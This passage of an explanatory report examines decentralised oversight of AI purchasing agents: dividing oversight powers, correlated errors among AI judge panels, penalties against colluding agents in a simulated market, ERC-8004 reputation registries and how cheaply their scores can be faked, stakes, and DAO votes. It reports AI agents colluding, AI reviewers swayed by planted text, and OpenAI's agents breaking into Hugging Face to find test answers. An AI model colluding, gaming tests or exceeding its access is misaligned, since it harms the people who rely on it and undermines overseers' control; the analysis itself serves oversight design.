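Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI designed the test, monitored it and kept the logs. On 27 June it alone decided not to stop the test, and nobody outside the company could correct that decision. Decentralised oversight tries to arrange outside checks in advance.

### Four powers that can be divided

Oversight of an agent involves four powers: setting the rules, watching the agent, keeping the records and stopping the agent. A system can divide one of these powers among many parties and leave the other three with a single party.

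| Arrangement | Sets the rules | Watches | Keeps the records | Can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor does everything | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Five AI reviewers on the vendor's platform | Vendor | Five models | Vendor | Vendor |
| Order log on a blockchain | Vendor | Vendor | Many computers | Vendor |
| Firm, bank and auditor share the work | Firm | Auditor | Firm and auditor | Firm, and the bank by refusing payments |

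Five reviewers may catch an order that one would miss, but the vendor writes their instructions and can switch any of them off. A blockchain log would reveal attempts to alter old entries, but the vendor still decides what gets recorded. Only the last arrangement lets someone other than the vendor block a payment. Anyone who calls a system decentralised should say which of the four powers it divides.

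Dividing the powers can also leave the party that knows about a problem unable to act on it. The bank can refuse a $4,500 deposit but hasn't seen the quotes. The auditor has seen them but has no power to refuse the deposit, so it needs a quick way to reach the bank or the firm before the money is gone.

An agent becomes an overseer only if it has the task of finding faults, the information to find them and the power to block or escalate an order. Using more agents therefore does not necessarily add oversight. For example, the purchasing agent might get a price from one sub-agent, a delivery date from another and a draft order from a third. Four agents have then handled the order, but perhaps none had the job of asking whether the firm needs it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management research for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without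 questioning them. They warn that in a long chain of delegation, each agent may pass a subtle misunderstanding on to the next.

### The case for and against division

The argument for dividing oversight depends on three premises:

1. A single overseer can fail, have too much to check or have a conflict of interest.
2. Other overseers can correct its mistakes.
3. The overseers make their mistakes independently.

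There is good evidence that single overseers fail. Most of Anthropic's paid testers did, and a manager with 1,200 requests a day has too many to check. An overseer may also have a conflict of interest. For example, a vendor that earns a commission on every order has a reason not to block any. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) argues that a central regulator can likewise become a single point of failure or come under the influence of the companies it regulates, although the paper grants that a central authority offers clearer accountability.

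Whether other overseers can correct a mistake depends on how the firm sets them up. They need to see the evidence themselves, because an auditor who reads only the vendor's summary will repeat the vendor's errors. They also have to be willing to object. Tomašev and colleagues describe an "authority gradient", first studied in aviation, in which a large difference in rank or experience stops junior staff from speaking up. The researchers suggest that AI agents may behave similarly, since models tend to agree with whoever instructs them.

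Dividing oversight also has drawbacks, and delay is the easiest to calculate. In the drill-bit example, the faulty agent loses the firm $1,000 a minute. The firm loses $3,000 if one manager decides in three minutes, but $15,000 if three of five people have to agree and the third answers after 15 minutes. The firm could let any one of the five pause the agent but require three to restart it. This would make stopping fast, but each of them could also halt legitimate work.

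Sharing responsibility can also make everyone less careful. Suppose a manager working alone catches 70% of bad orders. The firm adds a colleague, and both relax because they know that someone else is checking. If each now catches 45%, and their misses are independent, together they catch

1 − 0.55² ≈ 70%.

The firm pays for two reviewers and gets the result it had with one. After a loss, each reviewer can also blame the other. Giving each a named duty, such as checking suppliers or prices, makes it clear who missed what, but then only one reviewer checks each item.

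### Majority votes and vetoes

The benefit of a panel depends mostly on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently. A majority is right when at least three of them are, which happens with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%.

Under the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty, if every voter is independent and more likely right than wrong.

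Now suppose that half the time all five copy one reviewer. The majority is then right only 80% of the time in those cases, so its overall accuracy is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 94% ≈ 87%.

The copying removes half of what the firm gained by using a panel.

The firm must also decide how many votes it takes to block an action. If any one of five reviewers can block, and each independently blocks 5% of harmless actions by mistake, the panel will block 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of them. With 1,200 harmless actions a day, that means about 270 mistaken blocks, which would take the manager more than two hours to clear at 30 seconds each.

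The table assumes that each reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. In the copying columns, all five copy one reviewer half the time.

| Votes needed to block | Dangerous actions caught, independent | Harmless actions blocked, independent | Dangerous actions caught, copying | Harmless actions blocked, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.97% | 22.6% | 90.0% | 13.8% |
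| Two of five | 99.3% | 2.3% | 89.7% | 3.6% |
| Three of five | 94.2% | 0.1% | 87.1% | 2.6% |

Requiring two votes to block an action is a good compromise here. When reviewers are independent, it catches nearly as many dangerous actions as a single veto and blocks only a tenth as many harmless ones. When reviewers copy one another, the single veto is an even worse trade-off, because it catches almost no more dangerous actions than the two-vote rule but blocks nearly four times as many harmless ones. A single veto makes sense for a rare, irreversible purchase when a day's delay would do little harm.

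### Whether AI reviewers err independently

If a firm builds its panel from AI models, it seems doubtful that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared different models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they had guessed at random.

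Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak reviewers with strong ones could therefore make the votes less independent, even though each vote would be more reliable.

Shared errors matter even with one reviewer, because it may make the same mistakes as the agent. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it gave weaker models too much credit because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias using nine AI judges and a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but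 only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. Judges generally gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They warn that juries of AI models could amplify shared biases. The results are correlations from tests with known answers, so they don't show how often a reviewer would approve a purchase because the reviewer resembles the purchasing agent. They are still a reason to be wary of using one Claude model to review another, as auto mode does.

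Later studies estimated how much a panel is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together, the panel holds about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4 no number of judges is worth more than 2.5. In the copying example, the correlation is 0.5 and the five reviewers are worth about 1.7.

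*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as judging whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Across the datasets, differences in question difficulty explained at most about a third of such gaps. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, though a firm would need questions with known answers to identify that judge.

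Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 questions, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if they were independent. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since each of the three most closely correlated pairs contained models from two different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

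Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same tasks. Those estimates probably overstate how independent people are, because Kohli drew each human vote separately from the pooled answers, which removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

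Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave AI judges pairs of answers and asked which was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A majority vote of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. The majority vote of this panel was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than its individual members.

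Mixing strong and weak models made the panel's members more independent of one another. The three models and three of Google's Gemini models were together equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five smaller models that anyone can download raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the three strongest models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, it was right 71.3% of the time, against 68.0% for those three. Both gaps amount to about ten answers or fewer, so neither panel is clearly better.

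An average correlation can also hide the errors that matter most. If three of five reviewers believe a sentence planted on a supplier's page, they form a majority and the bad order goes through. Hossain and colleagues found that when a small group of judges shared a weakness like this, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority became less reliable. They suggest using a small set of examples with known answers to identify which judges fail together and to choose a voting rule. On eight other datasets, their method chose an ordinary majority vote every time.

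None of these studies tested reviewers on agents' actions, so the exact numbers may not carry over to purchases. The shared weakness probably will, because many reviewers are the same models that took these tests. A firm is likely to get more independence from different kinds of overseer than from more models. A sentence planted on a page might persuade five AI reviewers, but a $5,000 limit enforced by the bank would still apply. Kohli notes that it is an open question whether panels that combine people and models would be more independent.

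### Public governance graphs

Overseers can check one another's work more easily if the rules and records are public. In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested such a system in *Institutional AI*, using agents that might collude. They simulated a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two AI agents each ran a firm that could make two products. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits. They could avoid competing and keep prices high if each concentrated on a different product.

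The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each, using six pairings of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one condition, the agents simply had to maximise profit. In another, their prompts also prohibited collusion and dividing the market. The third used a governance graph, a published set of states that a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. It worked as follows:

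1. After each round, a program called the Oracle looked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product.
2. If it found enough evidence, another program, the Controller, moved the firm one step along a ladder from active to warning, fined and suspended.
3. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could produce nothing for several rounds.
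4. Firms could return to good standing by competing normally, and the Controller recorded every step in a log that it could add to but not change.

| Measure | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

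The governance graph reduced the average score in all six pairings. The written prohibition made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. These results suggest that a rule with a penalty controls an agent better than an instruction does.

The design follows a simple theory of deterrence. If p is the chance that the system catches collusion, S the expected penalty and G the extra profit from colluding, a firm has no reason to collude when

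p × S ≥ G.

If collusion earns an extra $400 and the system catches it half the time, the penalty must be at least $800. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define G as the gain from a single round, so the penalty must be larger if firms can collude for several rounds before anyone notices. In runs with at least one penalty or warning, the first took effect around round five on average.

The results may overstate how much collusion the system prevented. The collusion score measures how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, and the Oracle checks for the same two things. The system also instructed firms to diversify, so agents could improve their scores by following that advice without competing harder on price. Total profits fell by about 16% compared with no governance, but fines account for some of this, so the fall doesn't show how much buyers gained.

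The Controller issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. The results do not include a false-positive rate, so the Controller may have penalised some firms for harmless behaviour. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a two-firm market is a narrow test and that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

The experiment also did not test divided oversight. The researchers wrote the rules, one Oracle watched the market, and one Controller kept the log and imposed the penalties. Publishing the rules and the log would let an outsider rerun the decisions and find mistakes, but only afterwards and without the power to overrule the Controller. A fair test of division would keep the same rules and penalties and compare one Oracle with several run by different parties.

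### ETHOS

The fullest proposal for dividing all four powers is ETHOS (Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System), which Chaffer and colleagues published in December 2024. If it existed, the purchasing agent would pass through it roughly as follows.

- **Registry:** The agent would receive a digital identity in a global registry on a blockchain. The entry would hold its risk tier, audit results and certificates, with sensitive details encrypted.
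- **Risk tiers:** The registry would place it in one of four tiers, according to its autonomy, the complexity of its decisions, its ability to adapt and its possible impact. Agents with unacceptable risk would face a ban, high-risk agents would need audits and continuous monitoring, moderate-risk agents would need disclosure and checks for bias, and minimal-risk agents could certify themselves.
- **Monitoring:** Services called oracles would send data about its performance to the blockchain. Validators would put up money, confirm the data by majority and lose some of the money if they confirmed something false.
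- **DAO oversight:** Governments, developers, auditors, ethicists and users would vote on the rules and on whether to admit high-risk agents. Relevant expertise and a good reputation would give a voter more weight.
- **Dispute resolution:** Someone harmed by the agent could file a complaint. Independent verifiers would check the stored records, and a smart contract would carry out the decision, for example by paying compensation or restricting the agent's access to data.
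- **Insurance:** New kinds of legal entity would limit liability for AI agents, and compulsory insurance would ensure that there was money to pay for harm.

ETHOS is a design that its developers based on a review of earlier work on law, ethics and technology, not on building or testing a system. Some of its parts exist separately.

| Part | What exists | What ETHOS adds without a test |
|---|---|---|
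| Registry | Technical standards for registering agents, including the draft ERC-8004 | One global registry that authorities and businesses rely on |
| Risk tiers | The risk categories in the European Union's AI Act | Automatic changes of tier as new data arrives |
| DAO oversight | DAOs that govern funds and software | A DAO that decides which AI agents may operate |
| Dispute resolution | Designs for online courts that pay jurors | Rulings on whether an agent acted ethically |
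| Insurance | Ordinary liability insurance | Compulsory cover for a new kind of legal entity |

The technical foundations are also young. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 70 standards for the Ethereum blockchain and found that only two of the 13 directly about AI or agents were final. Developers often use draft standards, so this count doesn't measure adoption. Xia and colleagues also point out that current proof systems can't formally verify a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small for a model today. ETHOS would use zero-knowledge proofs to confirm that an agent meets ethical standards. Such a proof could show that the agent passed a specified test for bias, but people would still have to agree that the test was a good one.

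Even the risk tiers would be hard to apply. Chaffer and colleagues list financial management as high risk and workplace tools as moderate risk. The purchasing agent arguably fits both categories, and its tier would determine whether it needed continuous monitoring or little more than a notice to users. If developers vote on the boundary between tiers, they will help decide how closely the system monitors their own products.

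A permanent record can still hold a wrong figure, although Chaffer and colleagues expect such records to eliminate disputes over the facts. Several validators could check the figure, but they would all confirm the same mistake if they relied on one oracle or used similar AI models. Correlated errors are therefore as much a problem for validators as for panels of judges.

ETHOS would use smart contracts to act faster than a vote could, but someone would first have to define unfairness in code. Freezing the purchasing agent's registry entry would not stop it from spending unless its suppliers or bank checked the registry before accepting each order.

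## Public registries, reputation scores and financial stakes

Suppose the purchasing agent is looking for a used lathe. Another AI agent, a broker nobody at the firm has dealt with, offers to find one for a $4,500 deposit. The manager has to approve the payment, but she knows no more about the broker than the purchasing agent does. The two agents have no common employer and perhaps no common regulator. Tomašev and colleagues list four options for an agent in this position: do the task itself, appoint a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, use an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one.

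Four kinds of evidence might help it decide about a new one.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The broker controls the same account as before | Who is behind the account, and whether the broker is any good |
| Reputation | Certain accounts posted certain ratings | Whether they were real customers, and whether their jobs resembled this one |
| Validation of work | A named checker examined a particular piece of work | Whether the checker was competent and honest |
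| Financial stake | The broker's owner has money to lose | Who decides that the broker cheated, and whether the money covers the harm |

A decentralised identifier provides only the first of these.

### How ERC-8004 works

*ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for publishing such evidence on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft in August 2025. According to Singh (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the proposal. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. If the broker used it, the process would be as follows.

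1. The broker's owner creates an entry in the identity registry. The blockchain stores an identification number, the owner's account and a link. The link leads to a file, usually kept elsewhere, that describes the broker and says how to contact and pay it.
2. After a job, a client posts feedback to the reputation registry. The blockchain stores a number and two labels, such as "quality" or "uptime". A separate file can hold details and proof of payment, but the client doesn't have to supply one.
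3. The owner can ask a validator to check a piece of work. The validator posts a score from 0 to 100 to the validation registry, and the evidence stays off the blockchain.

Only the owner, or someone the owner appoints, can change the broker's entry. Anyone else can rate the broker. A client can withdraw a rating, but the record of it remains, and anyone can post a reply.

The identity is also transferable. Ratings are attached to the identification number, so a fraudster could buy a well-rated broker and inherit its record. The owner can change the file, or the model behind the broker, without losing any ratings.

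### What the registries contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, June 2026) covers every identity and reputation record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch on each chain to 13 May 2026. The records include 173,473 agents and 155,300 pieces of feedback. The study leaves out the validation registry, which had not launched on any of the three chains.

| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
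|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback that cites no payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
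| Rated agents left with no feedback after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most entries are placeholders. BNB Smart Chain looks better because most of its agents have valid files, but 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on that chain, share a single description of a trading agent. The abstract describes the listed services as "live", but the study counted any service that a valid file declared, so the share of working agents could be even lower.

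Some mass registration is legitimate. Platforms register identities for their customers, and one account transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses. Reserving an identity before building the agent is also legitimate. But a buyer can't treat the number of registered agents as the number offering services.

### How cheaply someone can change a score

Xiong and colleagues tested whether an agent's average rating could support a decision to trust it. The registry failed all four of their conditions: the ratings must measure the same thing, a few hostile reviewers must not be able to control the result, each rating must reflect a real transaction, and manipulation must cost more than it earns.

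The registry accepts almost any number, so one client can post a score out of 5, another a score out of 100 and a third the agent's revenue in dollars. A plain average mixes them all. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one new rating can move the average to any target τ by taking the value

(n + 1) × τ − n × m.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

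Limiting ratings to the range 0 to 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still post several perfect scores. Raising the average from m to τ then takes

n × (τ − m) ÷ (100 − τ)

perfect scores, rounded up. A broker with four ratings that average 80 needs four more to reach 90, which would cost about one cent on Base. For the median agent on each chain, one is enough.

Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, the median had earned $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating. This shows how cheap manipulation is, but past income doesn't measure what a fraudster could steal. The sums were also tiny, and the study did not investigate whether anyone had lost money because of a false score.

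### Coordinated reviewers

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain votes or reputation. To stop owners from rating their own agents, ERC-8004 blocks ratings from accounts the registry links to the agent. But an owner can open another account, put a little money in it and post a rating from there.

To find such accounts, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's first funds came from and flagged groups with a common source. A common source doesn't prove coordination, because unrelated people may have withdrawn their first funds from the same exchange. The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, one group of 20 accounts wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and most of those ratings were exactly 70.

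The method can also miss coordinated accounts, because it doesn't count a smart contract as a common source of funds. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts were never active again.

Among agents that also had other feedback, coordinated feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Much of the coordinated feedback may come from automated programs that rate everything in the registry rather than from sellers promoting themselves. Either way, a buyer can learn little about an agent's work from the scores.

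Xiong and colleagues conclude that an agent can't rely on these scores to decide whether to trust a stranger. The evidence is strong because the problems with the average follow from the registry's rules and would remain even if some of the flagged reviewers were genuine. The extent of coordination is less certain. The paper's abstract reports that removing flagged feedback leaves 72.3% of rated agents on BNB Smart Chain with no feedback, but the detailed results give 77.9%.

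### The designers' position and later evidence

Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the proposers of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard and revised the paper after receiving their feedback. A draft of *ERC-8004* warned that Sybil attacks could inflate scores and described the protocol's contribution as making ratings public in a common format. Its designers expected other companies to work out which reviewers to believe.

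That draft also limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required clients to get the agent's signed permission before leaving feedback. The live registry has neither safeguard. The permission rule would have stopped strangers from attacking an agent's score, but a dishonest broker could have authorised its own fake clients and refused permission to a client who seemed likely to complain.

Some companies now filter the ratings. Quicknode, which runs a website for browsing the registry, calculates its score only from ratings between 0 and 100 that have an approved label. The filter helps when raters use different scales, but it would still count a fake rating of 100. Buyers also have to rely on the company that chose the filter, even though many computers keep the underlying records.

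In a newer measurement, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined Ethereum up to 9 June and found that about 95% of agents had no recorded clients and that registered agents rarely rated one another. Most of the feedback came from ordinary accounts, but AI agents can use these too, so people didn't necessarily write it. One reader responded that agents may work together without recording it on a blockchain, and OB-David agreed that Ethereum's high fees probably hide some activity. Agents may therefore cooperate more than the records show, but this doesn't make the recorded scores more reliable.

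### Building a reputation on easy jobs

Ratings from real customers can also mislead. Suppose the broker honestly completes 200 orders for $5 each and receives 200 perfect scores. It then takes the firm's $4,500 deposit and disappears. Even if the firm gives it a zero, its average falls only to 99.5 out of 100.

Weighting each rating by order value would reduce the broker's average to about 18 after the theft, but the broker would still have had a perfect score beforehand. The purchasing agent should therefore look for past jobs of similar size and difficulty, just as the firm should keep a separate record of its own agent's work on each kind of order.

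A broker with a ruined reputation can also register again under a new name. Buyers can protect themselves by treating every new agent with suspicion, but this makes it hard for an honest newcomer to get its first job.

### Remedies and what they give up

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the registry. *AgentValve* (October 2026) instead proposes limiting how much a buyer can pay a seller according to the trust that honest agents have already extended to it. If they have extended $500 of trust to a group of accounts, the total stays at $500 even if someone adds a thousand fake accounts to the group.

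| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale and a median instead of an average | One extreme rating controlling the score | Fake reviewers may outnumber real ones | Freedom to post other measures, such as revenue, in the same score |
| Proof of payment for every rating | Free ratings by strangers | A seller can pay itself | Privacy about who buys from whom |
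| A cap on the influence of each funder or verified person | One party rating through many accounts | An attacker can use separate sources of money or borrow identities | Anonymity, and some influence for real customers who share a funder |
| A deposit for posting a rating | Cheap mass ratings | A rich attacker can still pay | Access for reviewers with little money |
| Payment limits based on trust links | Fake accounts raising the limit | A trusted agent can turn dishonest | Access for newcomers without links |

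A median would not help much on Base, where flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the feedback. Proof of payment works only if someone verifies it, which the registry currently doesn't do. On Base, ratings that claimed a payment were just as likely to come from flagged reviewers as ratings that claimed none.

Even a verified payment may not be a real sale. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, the developers of the AgentBond system say that nobody can fake its reputation scores, because they come from recorded transactions such as completed jobs and lost deposits. But a seller that controls a second account could hire itself 30 times with the same $1,000 and show $30,000 of completed work, paying only the fees. A commission on each job would make this more expensive, though honest sellers would pay it too.

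### How large a stake has to be

A stake is money that an agent's owner locks up and loses if the agent cheats. Like the fines for collusion, a stake deters an owner who cares only about money when the stake multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from cheating.

Suppose the broker could gain $10,000 by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught. The stake must then exceed $10,000 ÷ 0.5 = $20,000. This assumes the broker keeps the $10,000 even when caught. If the system can also take that money back, the stake only has to exceed $10,000.

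The required stake rises quickly as cheating becomes harder to detect. With a 5% chance of detection, it must exceed $200,000. Stakes therefore work best for tasks that are easy to check, but those are also the tasks where buyers need them least.

One stake may also have to cover many jobs. If the broker handles ten jobs at once and can gain $10,000 by cheating on each, it could cheat all ten clients on the same day. To deter this, the stake would have to exceed $100,000 even if detection were certain. A client who sees a $25,000 stake needs to know how many other clients rely on it.

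Stakes also cost honest agents money. At an interest rate of 5%, locking up $20,000 costs $1,000 a year, or about $2.74 a day, so a quick release matters. Mistaken penalties can cost much more. If the system wrongly takes the stake in 1% of honest jobs, the average loss is $200 per job, and a broker who earns less than that would be better off leaving the market. A larger stake deters more cheating but makes each mistaken penalty more expensive.

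### Who decides that an agent cheated

ERC-8004 leaves stakes and penalties to outside systems. Two developers in the forum discussion describe designs they have put on test networks, where no real money is at risk.

In AgentChain, the client puts the payment in escrow, and the worker locks up a stake and returns a result. Anyone can dispute the result within 24 hours. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step of the calculation, which takes 11 rounds for a calculation of four billion steps. A proof of that one step settles the dispute, and the loser forfeits its stake.

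This removes most of the judgement from the decision, but it works only if the same calculation always gives the same result. It could show that the broker's software added up a price correctly, but not that the lathe is in good condition. It also depends on somebody checking within 24 hours. If workers rarely cheat, people who watch for cheating will seldom earn anything and may stop watching.

AgentBond instead gives disputes to three reviewers, who see the original request, the agent's program and its output. When two of them agree, the system releases the payment or refunds the client, and returns or takes the stake. Reviewers can judge the quality of the work, but they can also be wrong or corrupt. In a dispute over $10,000, a dishonest broker could pay two reviewers $3,000 each and keep $4,000. The risk of bribery depends largely on who chooses the reviewers and what they lose if they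 are caught.

A dispute on Polymarket, where people bet on future events, shows how stake-based judgement can go wrong with real money. Polymarket uses a system called UMA to settle contested results. Someone proposes a result and posts a bond, and anyone who disagrees can post one too. People who have staked UMA's tokens then vote, and those who vote against the majority lose a small part of their stake.

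In March 2025, UMA voters settled a market on Polymarket about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. They decided that it had, although the two governments had not yet signed one. Press reports put the amount bet at about $7 million. Critics accused one large UMA holder of casting about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds.

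The accusation doesn't prove that the holder corrupted the result, since a quarter of the votes is not a majority. But the penalties may have made the problem worse, because UMA penalises voters for disagreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. A voter who expects a large holder to vote "yes" has a financial reason to do the same. A panel that judged AI agents under these rules would have the same weakness.

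### When the harm is larger than the stake

A stake large enough to deter theft may be far too small to pay for an accident. Suppose the broker has staked $25,000 and sends the firm's confidential drawing to a competitor by mistake, costing the firm $200,000. Even if the firm receives the whole stake, it would have to recover the other $175,000 from the broker's owner or an insurer, and a blockchain account may not show who the owner is.

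The deterrence formula doesn't apply to this accident, because the broker gained nothing from it. A stake could still make the owner more careful, but an owner nobody can identify has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the value of the stake. The firm can reduce its exposure by giving unfamiliar agents only tasks that need little private information.

The money also belongs to the owner, not the agent. An owner with $25,000 at risk has a reason to choose a reliable model, limit what it can do and watch it closely. The agent will respond to the stake only if its training or instructions make it take the owner's losses into account, and a planted instruction could still divert it. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market, fines reduced collusion between AI agents, but the researchers had told those agents to maximise profit. An agent whose goal is to finish a task may ignore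 the stake. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find test answers, even though the intrusion was bound to harm OpenAI.

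## Collective votes over agents, and agents that vote

In the Polymarket dispute, people who held UMA's tokens voted on a contested bet. The members of a DAO could vote in the same way on what an AI agent may do. An AI agent could also vote on a member's behalf, which would make it one of the decision-makers. Votes over an agent can be slow, and a few large token holders can control them. An agent that votes can misjudge a proposal or be manipulated by text that somebody planted in it.

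### From proposal to execution

Suppose 40 small workshops form a DAO to buy supplies together through one purchasing agent. A smart contract holds their money and pays for orders of up to $5,000. After some bad purchases, a member wants to lower the limit to $1,000. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DAOs usually make such decisions, and the workshops would follow the same process.

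1. The member submits a proposal to change the limit, and the others discuss it on a public forum.
2. Members vote over several days. Most DAOs give each token one vote, so a workshop with 1,000 tokens has ten times as many votes as one with 100.
3. The proposal passes if enough tokens take part, which is called a quorum, and enough of them support it.
4. Some DAOs then have a waiting period, during which members can object or leave.
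5. The smart contract changes the limit to $1,000 and stops paying for larger orders.

The vote's result takes effect automatically only because the contract holds the money. If one workshop ran the agent on its own server and paid with its own card, the vote would be only a request to that workshop. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) add in *Slaying the Dragon* that DAOs often hold votes on a separate website to avoid blockchain fees, but the people who run the DAO may then fail to carry out the result.

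### What a seven-day vote lets through

Suppose the workshops' agent places 200 orders a day and starts buying the wrong filters. A member notices at once and proposes stopping it. If the vote takes seven days, the agent places

7 × 200 = 1,400 orders

before anyone counts the votes. A two-day waiting period raises this to 1,800. If each bad order loses $50, the delay costs the workshops $70,000 without the waiting period and $90,000 with it. In the exposure formula, the vote adds a week to the time it takes to decide.

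Votes therefore work better for setting rules in advance. Members can take a week to decide the agent's daily budget, its approved suppliers and who may pause it. The smart contract can then enforce the budget on every order without another vote.

For problems that the rules don't cover, a DAO can appoint an emergency council, a small group that can pause the agent without a full vote. The council might have seven members, any four of whom can pause the agent. If four do so within an hour, the agent sends only about eight more orders.

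The council restores some of the central power that the DAO was meant to remove. Four people can now halt purchases that the other members want, as can a thief who steals four of their keys. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes two DAOs, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, that elect seven-member councils for six-month terms to make both general and urgent decisions. After an election, the outgoing members have to hand over control of the shared account themselves, so a defeated council could refuse to give it up.

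The workshops could limit their council to pausing the agent, with no power to spend money or change the rules. They could also make each pause expire after 14 days unless the members vote to extend it. This would prevent the council from stopping the agent indefinitely, but a faulty agent would start up again if too few members voted.

### Who votes, and who decides

Low turnout is normal in DAOs. The table combines results from Balietti and colleagues, Pahari and colleagues, and *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025), which examined votes at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange.

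| Measure | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Average participation in DAO votes | 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in traditional corporations | Balietti and colleagues |
| Participation in the most recent votes in another analysis | 1–2% of eligible voters | Balietti and colleagues |
| Tokens registered to vote, among 36 DAOs that require registration | 21% on average | Pahari and colleagues |
| DAOs in which the ten largest holders have over half the voting power | 39 of 48 | Pahari and colleagues |
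| Voting power of those who cast more than 5% of the votes on a proposal, across 342 DAOs | 76.2% | Balietti and colleagues |
| Share of votes cast by the largest voter at Uniswap, 2020–2022 | 46% on average | *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* |

These figures are for accounts rather than people. One person may own several accounts, which would make power even more concentrated than it looks. An exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers in one account, which has the opposite effect. Company-run exchanges hold over 10% of outstanding tokens on average and rarely vote with them.

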